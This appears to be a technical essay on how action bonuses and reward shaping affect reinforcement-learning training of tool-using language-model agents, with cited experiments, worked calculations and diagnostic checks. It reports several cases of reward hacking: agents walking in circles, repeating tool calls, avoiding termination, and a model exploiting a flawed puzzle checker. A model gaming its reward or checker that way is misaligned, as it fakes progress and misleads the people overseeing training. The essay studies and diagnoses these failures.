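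In *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote reward functions for small grid worlds, including one where the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. One generated function for this world gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward, so 50 steps added up to 1.0 wherever they led. The agent walked in circles, accumulating a high reward while succeeding about 5% of the time. The task is hard to learn from its own reward alone, and agents without any shaping averaged only 2.3%, so the bonus did not ruin a working agent, but it did give a high training score to one that had barely learned the task.

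OpenPipe, a company that makes software for training agents, saw the same thing with tool calls. Its agent, ART·E, answers questions about an email inbox by searching messages, reading them and submitting an answer. The company trained a 14-billion-parameter model with GRPO, using four rollouts per question, and ended any rollout that went past ten steps. According to ZenML's *Building ART·E* (2025), OpenPipe first tried to encourage exploration by rewarding the model for extra turns. The model responded by repeating its latest tool call until it ran out of steps.

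This is a direct example of an agent finding the easiest call to make, but the evidence is limited. It comes from a second-hand summary of OpenPipe's work by ZenML, a machine-learning software company, with no bonus size, call counts or accuracy for that experiment. According to the summary, OpenPipe also tried partial credit for finding and reading the right email. Those rewards did not speed up training, probably because the model already answered correctly often enough to learn from the final result. No similar exploit is described in the summary.

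OpenPipe's successful version instead gave a small bonus for using fewer turns and kept correctness as the main reward (Corbitt, 2025, *How to Train Your Agent*). The average number of turns first rose above six, while the model was discovering what worked, and then fell below that of the untrained comparison models. The final agent answered 96% of the test questions correctly, against 90% for the best of those models. An early rise in tool calls can therefore be a stage in learning rather than the start of spam.

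#### A controller that stopped finishing

A 2026 student project for Stanford's CS224R course measured how a set of bonuses changed an agent's choice of actions. Two students used PPO to train a controller with about 7,000 parameters to repair faulty Python programs. At each step, the controller chose one of eight actions, such as editing the program, generating a new test, running the tests or terminating. An unmodified seven-billion-parameter language model wrote the code. Each attempt could last up to 20 steps.

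The task reward was 1 for terminating with all visible tests passing. The students compared three versions of the reward: the task reward alone, the task reward minus a charge for tokens and test runs, and the task reward plus eight shaping terms meant to encourage careful checking. The shaping terms included these payments:

- 0.02 for the first test run after each edit
- 0.05 for each failing test repaired
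- 0.05 for each valid new test
- 0.10 for a new test that caught an existing bug

The other four terms were small penalties, for example for repeating an action or terminating without testing. The students trained five controllers with each reward and tested them on 29 held-out problems:

| Late in training | Task reward minus costs | Task reward plus shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Share of actions that ran tests | 8% | 31% |
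| Share of actions that terminated | 19% | 4% |
| Average steps per attempt | 5.2 | 14.5 |
| Held-out problems solved | 78% | 0% |

All five controllers trained with the shaping terms scored zero. The language model on its own solved about 79% of the problems in a single attempt, so the controllers were preventing it from solving problems it could otherwise solve. Four of the five had solved 80–90% of a ten-problem sample after about nine updates. Three of those four had dropped to zero by update 19, and the fourth had by update 29.

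Repeated rewards would produce this shift towards testing and away from terminating, but the bonus for running tests cannot fully explain it. A controller spent 31% of its 14.5 steps per attempt running tests. These roughly 4.5 runs could earn at most 0.09. A new valid test that caught a bug earned much more, 0.15, so seven of them would beat the reward for finishing. The students had already restricted the test-run bonus to the first run after each edit, because the original version rewarded every run, but the collapse still happened. They did not remove the other reward terms one by one, so the experiment does not show which ones caused it.

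The zeros probably also exaggerate how much the controllers had changed. A controller that terminates with probability 0.04 at each step will do so within 20 steps in about 56% of attempts, so the controllers apparently still terminated many attempts during training. But the final test was deterministic. If that means always taking the most probable action, a controller that gives another action a slightly higher probability than terminating will never terminate. Choosing actions at random solved 48% of the same problems. The project is useful for showing the change in actions, but it is student work on one set of shaping terms, with about 4,000 training steps per controller.

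#### A summed reward that hid a fall in accuracy

Verma reports a similar divergence in his search agent, though the agent probably didn't spam calls. He first trained it on a weighted sum of two rewards and three penalties, and measured correctness by how much the agent's answer overlapped with the reference answer. Each component counted whether or not the answer was right.

The agent improved at first. Between steps 500 and 1,000, the summed reward rose to about 0.50, while average exact match, the share of answers identical to the reference, fell from about 26.8% to 19.9%. Around step 1,302, the run collapsed as the model's outputs grew until the length limit cut them off. Verma doubled the limit, but the run collapsed again at step 1,416. He concludes that the reward's structure was at fault, because the agent could earn the behavioural components without being correct, and he later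 made those components depend on correctness. The second collapse shows that the length limit was not the only problem, but it does not by itself establish that the reward was the cause.

He writes that the agent learned to "search a lot", but his table shows about one query per question at step 1,000, when grounding was about 88%. Two of the three penalties also discouraged searching. The numbers fit better with an agent that searched little and wrote answers that looked well supported than with one that spammed its tool. The run is therefore evidence that a summed reward can rise while accuracy falls, but only indirect evidence about action bonuses.

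It is also one author's account of his own training runs. Verma says he initially compared saved models on about 36 questions per dataset, which gives a margin of error of about 16 percentage points on each. Averaging over several datasets reduces the noise, but the seven-point fall is uncertain if the two figures came from those small tests.

### Overuse without a bonus

Agents can also learn to overuse a tool when the designer rewards only correct answers. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen2.5 models to use a Python interpreter from worked examples, then trained them on mathematics problems with a reward based only on the final answer. On competition questions, the seven-billion-parameter model went from 2.2 to 6.8 interpreter calls per problem.

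Some of that increase was probably useful, because accuracy improved greatly over the original model, but most of the calls contributed little to the answers. Zeng and colleagues tested this by continuing training with a penalty of 0.05 per call on correct answers. Averaged over three test sets, the 7-billion-parameter model's calls fell from 5.1 to 1.7 per problem, and its accuracy was 1.1 percentage points lower than with the outcome-only reward. The 32-billion-parameter model's calls fell from 2.8 to 1.1, and its accuracy rose slightly.

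When the reward depends only on the final answer, the best policy makes any call that raises the chance of success, even by 0.01 percentage points, however much time or computation it takes. That reward doesn't discourage useless calls either, but an action bonus also rewards harmful ones.

Verma also saw overuse without a bonus. When he removed the grounding reward and all the penalties, leaving only the reward for answer overlap, the agent made many redundant searches and training collapsed. He stopped the run at around step 600. This was the clearest case of spam in his experiments, and he regards the penalty on searches as the protection against it.

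These results make a rising call count weak evidence that a bonus caused the increase. To find out, a designer needs a second run with the same starting model and data but no bonus. The evidence from outcome-only training is also limited, because Zeng and colleagues studied one tool, Python, and one subject, mathematics. An unnecessary calculation there may do less harm than a misleading search result.

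### Checks that expose spam

The simplest check is to log each component of the reward separately. In the search example with a bonus of 0.3, the total reward rises from 0.79 to 0.93, but separate plots show that the bonus doubles while the task reward ends slightly below where it began. The number of calls per rollout, the share of repeated calls and the share of rollouts that reach the turn limit help distinguish padding from useful work. Verma records details like these for every rollout, including the text of each query and the documents it returned, because exploitation of a reward can't be detected from that reward alone.

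An automatic alarm is possible, but its thresholds are hard to choose. Wang and colleagues flag a reward function when the average shaped reward exceeds 0.5 and success is below 20%. That rule catches an agent walking in circles but would miss the agent that always searches, because it succeeds 63% of the time. The alarm can also interrupt useful learning. When they removed it on another grid-world task, average success went from 71% to 100%, although each condition had only three runs.

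Scoring held-out tasks on the task reward alone shows whether the agent is getting better at what the designer wants, provided the test is large enough. In the search example, distinguishing the peak of nearly 66% from the final 63% at two standard errors takes about 2,000 questions for each saved model, though testing both models on the same questions can reduce that number. A 14-point gap, such as that between always searching and searching only where it helps, takes fewer than 100. The tests should also be frequent, since the student controllers went from solving most problems to solving none within about ten updates.

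A held-out score is unreliable if the program that calculates it is flawed. Corbitt describes training a model on Connections, a puzzle that asks players to sort 16 words into four groups of four. The score jumped around step 40 because the model had started putting every word in every group, and the checker did not count the words. New puzzles scored by the same checker would have shown the same false improvement. Reading the model's answers revealed the error immediately.

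The most direct check on the action itself is to disable it and test the same trained agent again. If the agent in the search example can still answer unaided as well as before, the check gives these results:

| Policy | Success with search | Success with search disabled | Difference due to search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search only where it helps | 77% | 65% | +12 points |
| Always search | 63% | 65% | −2 points |

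For the agent that always searches, disabling the tool lowers success from 70% to 30% on questions where search helps and raises it from 60% to 80% on the others. These effects nearly cancel in the average, so a designer who sees only the two-point difference might discard a valuable tool when the problem is that the agent uses it on every question.

Zeng and colleagues made this kind of comparison on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They tested ReTool-32B, a model trained by reinforcement learning to use Python. On questions it usually solved without the tool, it scored 98.1% without it and 91.8% with it. On the rest, it scored 13.0% without the tool and 12.2% with it. It called Python about three times per question in both groups. But Zeng and colleagues appear to have sorted the questions using the same attempts that supplied the scores without the tool. If so, lucky attempts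 would have put some harder questions in the easy group and inflated that group's score without the tool, so part of the six-point drop may be an artefact. Using separate attempts for sorting and scoring would avoid this.

An agent that has called a tool on every task for thousands of updates may also have lost some of its ability to work without it. Disabling the tool would then make the calls look more valuable than they are. The designer can get a second baseline by testing the model as it was before training, also without the tool. If the agent calls the tool many times per task, the designer can lower the limit on calls instead of removing the tool. If an agent that makes 30 searches does just as well when it can make only three, the other 27 increased its reward only through the bonus.

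## Why training stays at constant use of the action

When an agent calls its tool on every task and further training doesn't change that, people often say it is stuck in a local optimum. The phrase covers three different situations, and a fix for one may do nothing for the others. In the search example, they differ in what happens when the agent searches slightly less often on questions where search hurts:

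| Situation | Effect of slightly fewer harmful searches | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Constant use is the best policy for the training reward | Reward falls | The bonus is larger than the harm, here 0.2 |
| Constant use is on a plateau | Reward rises, but the gradient is almost zero | The bonus is below 0.2 or gone, and the agent answers well without searching |
| Constant use is a real local optimum | Reward falls, although a larger change would raise it | Searching less helps only if another behaviour changes too |

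With a bonus of 0.3, always searching earns the highest shaped reward, so more exploration or a better algorithm will only make the agent settle on that policy faster. The designer has to change the reward to get a different policy.

A designer can tell these situations apart by making the trained agent skip the search on some questions of one kind. About 40 rollouts with search and 40 without are enough to detect a gap of 0.2 at two standard errors. If skipping raises the task reward but lowers the shaped reward, the bonus is keeping the agent searching. If skipping raises both, the agent is on a plateau. If skipping lowers the task reward on questions that the original model answered well without search, the agent may have to relearn how to answer them that way before searching less can help.

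### A gradient that fades

Suppose there is no bonus, and the agent has a separate logit for questions where search hurts. The outcome gap is −0.2, so the gradient lowers the search probability p at every value between 0 and 1, and there is no local optimum. But the logit falls at a rate of only 0.2 × p(1 − p), and a small change in the logit changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. Together these give

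dp/dt = −0.2 · p²(1 − p)²

At p = 0.99, p falls about 640 times more slowly than at p = 0.5. For a gap g, the time to get from a starting probability p₀ down to 0.5 is

T = (1/|g|) ∫ dp / (p²(1 − p)²), integrated from 0.5 to p₀

= (1/|g|) · [ (2p₀ − 1) / (p₀(1 − p₀)) + 2 ln(p₀ / (1 − p₀)) ]

With g = −0.2, the calculated times are:

| Starting search probability | Time to reach 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 66 |
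| 0.99 | 541 |
| 0.999 | 5,064 |

Time here is the number of updates multiplied by the step size, so 541 units are 5,410 updates at a step size of 0.1. The agent spends nearly 90% of that time getting from 0.99 to 0.9.

The same formula gives the time an agent takes to saturate. With a bonus of 0.3, a harmful search has a net gain of 0.1, and p takes 1,082 units to climb from 0.5 to 0.99. The return takes half as long, because the gap of −0.2 is twice as large. A plateau is a much bigger problem when the agent reached it quickly. If repeated payouts give searching a net gain of 1, the climb takes 108 units and the return takes five times as long.

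These figures assume exact gradients and a logit that the agent can adjust separately. They don't convert directly into training steps for a language model, partly because common optimisers such as Adam rescale small gradients. Rescaling makes the steps larger, but it adds no information beyond what is in the rollouts.

### Groups with nothing to compare

GRPO learns whether to search by comparing rollouts that searched with rollouts that didn't. If all eight rollouts in a group searched, their advantages add up to zero and the pushes on the decision to search cancel exactly. The group can still teach the agent which queries work, but it provides no information about whether to search at all. The calculated share of such groups rises quickly with p:

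| Search probability | Groups of 8 in which every rollout searched | Groups of 64 in which every rollout searched |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 43% | 0.1% |
| 0.99 | 92% | 53% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 94% |

At p = 0.99, nearly all the groups of eight that include rollouts both with and without a search have exactly one without. On a question where search hurts, that rollout fails 20% of the time, and the update then usually makes searching more likely. The direction is still correct on average, but in an update based on 64 groups, only about five contain both kinds of rollout.

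An algorithm with a critic can compare a single unaided answer with the predicted return, so it doesn't need both choices in the same group, but it still has to sample the unaided answer. Garg, Tosatto and colleagues (2021) show in *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* that as a policy approaches certainty, both the mean and the variance of the usual gradient estimate go to zero. Neither the average update nor random variation between updates is then likely to move the agent away from its current choice.

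Their alternative changes only the logit of the action taken, by the reward minus a baseline. Random variation in reward then changes the policy even when the agent always takes the same action, and eventually the agent tries another. A baseline that is too high also helps, because it lowers the logit of whichever action the agent keeps taking. Garg and colleagues tested this on small decision problems and standard reinforcement learning environments, where it did as well as or better than the usual estimate. They note that averaging over larger batches weakens the random changes. With GRPO's group mean as the baseline, these changes would disappear in a group where every rollout searched, because the advantages add up to zero.

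### Bad alternatives make the plateau worse

When the policy chooses only between searching and not searching, training is slow to reverse a wrong preference but always moves the policy in the right direction. With three or more options, training can first move the policy further towards the wrong one.

Suppose that on questions where search hurts, an unaided agent can either reason at length and succeed 80% of the time, or answer hastily and succeed 30% of the time. Searching succeeds 60% of the time. The agent searches on 98% of attempts, reasons at length on 0.5% and answers hastily on 1.5%. Its average success is 59.65%, slightly below what searching earns, because the hasty answers pull the average down. For a softmax policy, which computes probabilities from a logit for each option, the gradient on each logit is the option's probability times its advantage:

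| Option | Probability | Advantage | Push on the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 0.98 | +0.0035 | +0.0034 |
| Reason at length | 0.005 | +0.2035 | +0.0010 |
| Answer hastily | 0.015 | −0.2965 | −0.0044 |

Long reasoning has by far the largest advantage, but training reinforces searching more than three times as strongly because searching is so common. This lasts until long reasoning is at least 0.75 times as common as hasty answering.

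*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) derives this kind of threshold and shows how large the delay can be. Its example has three actions with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. Starting from probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, the policy was close to optimal after 100 iterations. With the first two probabilities swapped, the policy moved towards the second-best action and took more than 7,000 iterations to leave it.

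They also proved that the policy eventually reaches the optimum. In a problem with a single state, the shortfall in expected reward after t iterations is at most 1/(c²t), where c is the best action's lowest probability during training. If that probability drops to 0.001, the bound is a million divided by t, which guarantees very little in a run of realistic length. The proof assumes exact gradients and a separate logit for every action in every state. In problems with many states, it also assumes that training can start in any of them. This last assumption fails for an agent that can practise answering without a search only after it chooses to skip the search.

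The delay can be much worse when one decision depends on another. In *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2021) constructed a problem with only three actions where the number of iterations grows at least as fast as the number of states raised to a power, and that power grows exponentially with how far ahead the agent must look. This happens even with exact gradients and a reasonable starting policy. Li and colleagues designed the problem to be difficult, so delays this long are possible but may not be typical.

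In *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, Mei and Osband (2026) trained a neural network for between 1 and 10,000 steps to give the same wrong digit for every image of a handwritten number. They then gave it 10,000 steps of policy gradient training with a reward for correct answers. The longer the initial training lasted, the more errors the network still made at the end. After the initial training, the network resembled a model that has learned to call a tool on everything, although classifying digits is a much simpler task.

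Their algorithm gives more weight to rare actions that turn out well and less to rare actions that turn out badly. Its final error hardly depended on how long the network had been trained to give the wrong answer. But ignoring bad results can lower the reward when the same parameter controls an action in different situations. In one example, an action earns 10 in one state and loses 100 in another, and the agent must use it equally often in both. With ordinary policy gradient, the agent correctly stops using it. With a version of their algorithm that ignores every negative advantage, the agent keeps using it one time in eleven and averages a reward of about −4 instead of 0. A tool that helps slightly on some questions and does serious harm on others could cause the same failure.

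### When small changes really do make things worse

The agent could instead choose among the three options in two steps, first deciding whether to search and then, if it doesn't, whether to reason at length. An agent that has searched on every question for thousands of updates may rarely reason at length when it doesn't search. If it does so only 10% of the time, its attempts without searching succeed 35% of the time on average, compared with 60% for searching. The gradient therefore correctly increases searching, given how badly the agent answers without it.

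Unaided attempts also teach the agent to reason at length, and once it does so more than 60% of the time, skipping the search becomes worthwhile. But unaided attempts become rarer as training continues. If the agent starts at a search probability of 0.99, exact gradients reduce them from one in 100 to about one in 14,000 before the trend reverses. If it starts by reasoning at length on only 5% of unaided attempts, those attempts fall to about one in 6.5 million. Exact gradients eventually move the agent away from constant searching, so this is not strictly a local optimum, but no real training run would sample enough unaided attempts for that to happen.

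Sharing parameters can turn it into a real local optimum. Suppose a single habit controls how long the agent reasons, whether or not it has searched. Reasoning at length after a search overruns the length limit more often and lowers success from 60% to 50%. An agent that always searches and reasons briefly then loses reward if it changes either behaviour alone:

| | Reasons briefly | Reasons at length |
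|---|---|---|
| Searches | 60% | 50% |
| Doesn't search | 30% | 80% |

If the agent skips the search less than one time in six and reasons at length less than half the time, the gradient pushes the rates of both behaviours towards zero. Further training therefore makes constant searching harder to escape. To escape it, the agent needs enough attempts in which it both skips the search and reasons at length, which a designer could supply with worked examples of reasoning without search.

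Shared parameters don't always create a trap. In the example with rewards of 10 and −100, ordinary policy gradient still found the best policy that the shared parameter allowed. *Rethinking The Global Convergence Of Softmax Policy Gradient With Linear Function Approximation* studies policies whose logits are weighted sums of fixed features, and finds that convergence to the optimum depends on conditions on those features, not on how closely they can fit the rewards. Such conditions are hard to check in a large language model, where the features change during training. A designer who sees constant tool use therefore can't assume that it is a true local optimum or that training will eventually correct it.

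### Overcommitting to the easier reward

The calculations with exact gradients assume small steps. With large steps, an agent can saturate in a few updates. For example, a single update that adds 4.6 to the logit moves p from 0.5 to 0.99, and returning to 0.5 at a gap of −0.2 then takes 541 units.

*The Cliff of Overcommitment with Policy Gradient Step Sizes* (Jordan, Neumann and colleagues, 2024) studied this in a two-dimensional world with two goals. A nearby goal gave a reward of 1, a distant one gave 10, and each move subtracted 0.01. Agents were trained with 800 randomly chosen step sizes, each for up to 2,000 iterations of 50 attempts. Agents with small step sizes learned slowly but usually found the distant goal. The chance of success dropped sharply at step sizes slightly above the best one, and the paper calls this drop the cliff of overcommitment.

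In the failed runs, the policy's entropy fell early. Entropy measures how random a policy is, and is zero when the policy always takes the same action. The failed policies mostly settled at a mediocre return with low entropy, which suggests that they had stopped exploring rather than become unstable. Jordan and colleagues saw the same cliff with PPO, and a broadly similar pattern when PPO trained a simulated four-legged robot. Large step sizes do not fully explain the failures, because some neural-network policies also failed with small steps.

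An action bonus resembles the nearby goal because the agent finds it sooner and collects it more reliably than the task reward. The agent can overcommit even if every update improves the policy. Jordan and colleagues point out that moving all of the probability to any better-than-average action improves the policy but leaves the agent unable to discover anything better. An agent that fails most questions can improve its shaped reward in this way by searching every time.

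### Can one reward reinforce an action without limit?

Alex Turner argues that the usual advantage formula itself encourages this kind of collapse. In *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, he and Michael Einhorn describe a model that completes the phrase "We had a" with either "wedding", for a reward of 1, or "party", for a reward of 0.5. The two words start out equally likely, and the critic starts at 0 and always predicts the last reward it saw:

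| Word chosen | Critic before | Advantage | Probability of "wedding" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| wedding | 0 | +1 | 0.73 |
| party | 1 | −0.5 | 0.82 |
| party | 0.5 | 0 | 0.82 |
| wedding | 0.5 | +0.5 | 0.88 |

Each time the model outputs "party", the critic's prediction falls. The next "wedding" then gets a higher reward than predicted, so training reinforces it again. The logit for "wedding" grows without limit even though the rewards never change.

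Turner proposes subtracting Q(s, a), the prediction for the action taken, instead of V(s), the prediction for the state. The advantage becomes r + γV(s′) − Q(s, a). Once the critic has learned that "wedding" earns 1, saying it again produces no update. In this simple setting, the total rise in each action's logit equals its reward, and the model ends up choosing "wedding" about 62% of the time.

The oscillation comes from a critic that updates too aggressively, as one commenter pointed out in defending the advantage formula as correct, but fixing the critic does not limit the logit. With an exact critic, the advantage of "wedding" is 0.5 × (1 − p), where p is its probability. That is positive for every p below 1, so the logit keeps growing, but more and more slowly. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) makes the general point that a softmax policy reaches a deterministic optimum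 only as its parameters go to infinity.

Other commenters questioned whether a limit is desirable, arguing that an agent that knows one action saves a life and another is murder should choose the first every time. Turner replied that he sees reward as a way to shape how a model makes decisions, not as a statement of what is best, so a model doesn't need unlimited reinforcement to reason correctly.

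The objection has merit for the search agent. If the agent started at p = 0.5 and its rewards equalled the average success rates, Turner's update would settle at a search probability of 60% where search helps and 45% where it hurts. The agent would succeed on about 66% of questions, compared with 77% if it searched only where search helps. A bonus of 0.3 would raise the search probability where search hurts only to 52%, so the update does protect against the bonus, but mostly because any reward changes the policy so little. If all rewards were multiplied by 20, the agent without the bonus would search almost always where search helps and almost never where it hurts, but with the bonus it would search 88% of the time where search hurts.

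Einhorn tested Turner's update on a small transformer playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. PPO quickly learned the best strategy, which was to alternate between cooperating and defecting. With Turner's update, the model first alternated and then drifted towards a more random policy, with inconsistent results across runs. The update prevented the model from collapsing onto one strategy, even though doing so was optimal in this game. The experiment supports the claim that the update keeps a policy random, but gives no evidence that it finds better policies. One commenter suggested that entropy or KL regularisation could have the same effect and has better-understood theory.

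### Entropy bonuses

An entropy bonus rewards the policy for being random. If τ is its weight, the gradient on the search logit θ becomes

p(1 − p)(g + b − τθ)

The new term pushes p towards 0.5, more strongly as p gets closer to 0 or 1. With τ = 0.1 and no action bonus, the calculated time to bring harmful searches down from 0.99 to 0.5 falls from 541 units to about 210. The factor p(1 − p) is still there, so the new term shortens the plateau but doesn't remove it.

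It is more useful for preventing saturation in the first place. With an action bonus of 0.3, harmful searches have a net gain of 0.1 and the logit settles at 0.1/τ:

| Entropy weight τ | Final probability of a harmful search |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.995% |
| 0.02 | 99.3% |
| 0.05 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 73% |

The agent still searches too much because the entropy bonus does not correct the reward. But when the agent searches 88% of the time, about two-thirds of groups of eight include at least one answer given without searching, so the agent keeps collecting evidence it can use if the designer changes the reward.

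Mei and colleagues proved that entropy regularisation speeds up convergence considerably, again with exact gradients and separate logits. However, the policy converges to a different target, in which each action's probability is proportional to exp(r/τ), where r is its reward. Turning the entropy bonus off later removes this bias, and they show that this works in problems with a single state. The designer has to decide when to turn it off, and the researchers' estimate of the right time depends on the reward gap between the best two actions, which is normally unknown.

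In a language model, the entropy bonus does damage because it applies to every token. Suppose one of 100,000 possible tokens earns a reward of 1 and the others earn nothing. With a weight of τ = 0.1, the best policy under the entropy-regularised reward picks the right token only 18% of the time, because spreading probability over the many wrong tokens adds so much entropy. With τ = 0.05 it is right 99.98% of the time, but about 19% of answers with 1,000 such tokens would still contain an error. A weight large enough to keep the model trying both options when it decides whether to call the search tool can therefore damage the rest of the text. Applying the bonus only at that decision would avoid most of this damage.

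When Verma trained his search agent, entropy collapsed at step 30 in one run and exploded in his next two versions. A fourth version used Clip-Higher, a change to PPO's clipping that lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster, but he found that this was not enough on its own. The fifth used Clip-Cov, which holds back updates on a small share of the tokens that contribute most to the loss of entropy. Entropy still oscillated, but less widely. These runs show that entropy is hard to control in a real search agent, but they don't isolate the effect of an entropy bonus or show whether the agent chose its searches better.

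### KL penalties

A KL penalty charges the policy for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. In the search example, a penalty of weight β holds the logit at

θ = θ_ref + (g + b)/β

where θ_ref is the reference model's logit. Unlike an entropy bonus, this does not reward nonsense, because tokens that the reference model considers very unlikely stay unlikely.

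The KL penalty can either prevent or preserve saturation, depending on how often the reference model searches. If the reference searches on 20% of questions and β is 0.1, an agent given an action bonus of 0.3 still searches on only 40% of the questions where search hurts. But if the reference searches 99% of the time, the agent searches on 93% of those questions even with no action bonus. A reference might search that often because its worked examples always included a search, or because the designer replaced it with a recent version of the agent. Longer training doesn't lower the agent's search rate in this case, because the penalty keeps the agent close to the reference.

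## What happens when the bonus is removed

A training score can drop sharply for two reasons when a designer removes an action bonus. The score may drop only because it no longer includes the bonus, while the agent behaves as it did before. Or the agent's behaviour may change as it trains on the task reward alone, and sometimes it stops taking the action altogether.

### A lower score for the same behaviour

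In the search example, removing a bonus of 0.3 changes the scores like this:

| Policy | Score with the bonus | Score without it | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0 |
| Search only where it helps | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.09 |
| Always search | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.30 |

The agent that always searches still answers 63% of questions correctly after the bonus is removed. Its score is now below the 0.65 of an agent that never searches, but its task reward was already below 0.65 before the removal. The score drops by the bonus per search multiplied by the average number of searches. For example, an agent that makes 30 searches, with a bonus of 0.05 for each, and answers 43% of questions correctly falls from 1.93 to 0.43.

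Plotting the task reward separately shows which kind of collapse has happened. If the task reward stays level when the bonus ends, the agent hasn't changed yet, and restoring the bonus would raise the score without improving the agent.

### A critic trained on the old reward

Behaviour can change abruptly if the algorithm uses a critic, because the critic's predictions still include the bonus. Suppose the agent searches 99% of the time on every question. Just after the designer removes the bonus, the approximate advantages are:

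| Kind of question | Critic's prediction | Advantage of searching | Advantage of not searching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search helps | 1.0 | −0.3 | −0.7 |
| Search hurts | 0.9 | −0.3 | −0.1 |

Every search now gets a negative advantage, whether it helps or harms. Averaged over enough rollouts, this doesn't distort training, because the error lowers the advantages of searching and of answering without a search by the same amount, so the difference between them is still correct. But the agent rarely answers without searching. In a batch of 64 rollouts on questions where search helps, there is a 53% chance that every rollout searched, and the update then makes useful searches less likely. In the other batches, at least one rollout answered without searching, and the update makes useful searches more likely by a much larger amount.

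PPO's clipping can upset that balance. With a limit of 20% per round, the probability of searching can fall from 0.99 to 0.79, but the probability of not searching can only fall from 0.01 to 0.008. Adam's rescaling can also give many small gradients more weight than a few large ones. The agent may therefore search less on both kinds of question before the critic has learned the new reward.

The critic's error alone would not make the agent stop searching entirely, because once unaided answers become common, they also score below the critic's outdated predictions, and the error discourages them too. But an agent that searches equally often on both kinds of question has an average outcome gap of −0.02, so the task reward then pushes its search rate towards zero. This can swing the policy from always searching to never searching, although none of the experiments described in this section followed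 a critic through the removal of a bonus.

Some implementations reduce the risk. *Action Guidance* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) used a version of PPO that subtracts the batch's average advantage from every advantage, which cancels an error shared by all actions. A designer can also train separate critics for the task reward and the bonus, then discard the bonus critic when the bonus ends. Alternatively, the designer can pause policy updates while the critic relearns.

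When an agent can search many times, an outdated critic can have the opposite effect and keep it searching. The agent that makes 30 searches, with a bonus of 0.05 each, succeeds 70% of the time if it answers after three searches and 43% if it answers after 30. After three searches, the critic still expects the bonus and predicts a return of 0.43 + 27 × 0.05 = 1.78. With the bonus removed, one more search earns nothing and leads to a state with a predicted return of 1.73, so its one-step advantage is −0.05. Answering immediately earns 0.70 on average, so its advantage is −1.08. Searching therefore looks much better, although answering now earns 0.27 more than continuing to the limit. Advantage estimates that rely more on rewards the agent actually received reduce this error.

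### Why GRPO may barely react

GRPO has no critic and therefore no outdated predictions. The bonus disappears from the group's mean and from the rewards at the same time.

Removing the bonus can change almost nothing for an agent that always searches. If all eight rollouts in a group searched once, subtracting the 0.3 bonus from every reward leaves the advantages unchanged. At a search probability of 0.99, this happens in 92% of groups.

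Even if every rollout makes at least one call, the number of calls can still vary between rollouts. GRPO can then train the agent to make fewer harmful calls, but eliminating useless ones requires a small penalty per call, like the one Zeng and colleagues applied to Python calls.

An agent trained with GRPO can also abandon a tool quickly if its rollouts differ enough. *ParaVT* (2026), which trains video agents to use tools in parallel, includes a run with no reward or penalty for tool use. Calls fell from 2.5 per rollout to zero by the seventh step. A sudden drop after a bonus ends therefore doesn't prove that a critic caused it.

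### Reducing the bonus gradually

Annealing, or reducing the bonus over time, limits how far the agent saturates before the task reward takes over. Suppose the agent has a separate logit for questions where search hurts, starting at a search probability of 0.5. The designer can pay the full bonus of 0.3 and then stop, or reduce it in a straight line to zero. Over 600 units of time (updates multiplied by step size), the calculated results are:

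| Schedule | Highest probability of a harmful search | Groups of 8 at that point in which every rollout searched | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 for 300 units, then nothing | 96% | 72% | 4% |
| Straight line from 0.3 to 0 | 87% | 31% | 4% |

Both schedules end at the same probability because, with exact gradients, only the average bonus over the whole period matters. They differ in how much evidence the agent collects along the way. With annealing, most groups include an unaided answer even at the peak, so a real training run is more likely to match the calculation. If the designer gave the full bonus for all 600 units, harmful searches would reach 98% and take another 300 units without the bonus to return to 50%.

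This agent can already tell the questions apart and doesn't need a bonus, so the comparison shows only how the schedule affects saturation. For an agent that does need one, reducing the bonus linearly from 0.3 to 0 has the advantage of keeping it in the safe range of 0.02 to 0.2 for 60% of the schedule, even if the designer doesn't know where that range is. But once the bonus falls below 0.02, an agent that still hasn't learned when to search will start to abandon the tool.

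*Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* (Qin, Tan et al., 2025) compared a constant tool reward, a decaying one and none at all when training a 32-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems with a code interpreter. Without a tool reward, the model's early programs often failed, for example because it didn't import a module or print the result, and it soon went back to reasoning in text. With a constant reward, it learned to use the interpreter but kept adding calls until it ran out of space to submit an answer, and accuracy fell. The decaying reward prevented both problems.

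Adding the decaying reward to self-imitation, which trains the model again on its own successful rollouts, raised accuracy from 63.8% to 66.3% on AIME 2024 and from 56.9% to 60.1% on AIME 2025. On ALFWorld's household tasks with GRPO, the decaying reward raised the success rate of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 77.3% to 88.9%, but lowered that of a 7-billion-parameter model from 90.6% to 85.2%.

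Agents may keep making extra calls after the reward is removed. On factual questions, agents trained with this method made more than 14 search calls per question, which Qin and colleagues attribute to the encouragement to explore early in training. Some of these questions require several searches, but many need only one fact. Average accuracy was 40.7%, compared with 38.5% for Search-R1, so the extra calls did not make the agent worse overall. It is hard to say how many of the calls were due to the earlier reward without a count for the same agent trained with no tool reward.

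A designer may also choose never to remove the bonus entirely. In *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning*, Kong, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to prove mathematical results with a textbook it could search and read. A correct proof earned a reward of 1 and an incorrect one −1. Correct proofs that used the textbook also earned a bonus, which shrank from 1 to 0.25 over 50 training steps. They kept some bonus because they expected the model to consult the textbook less as it got better at solving problems unaided.

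With a reward only for correctness, accuracy rose from 51.5% to 74.9%, while the share of attempts that used the textbook fell from 36.9% to 6.7%. Adding the bonus raised that share to 79.9% and accuracy to 77.0%. Because the bonus never reached zero, the experiment doesn't show whether the model would have kept using the textbook without it.
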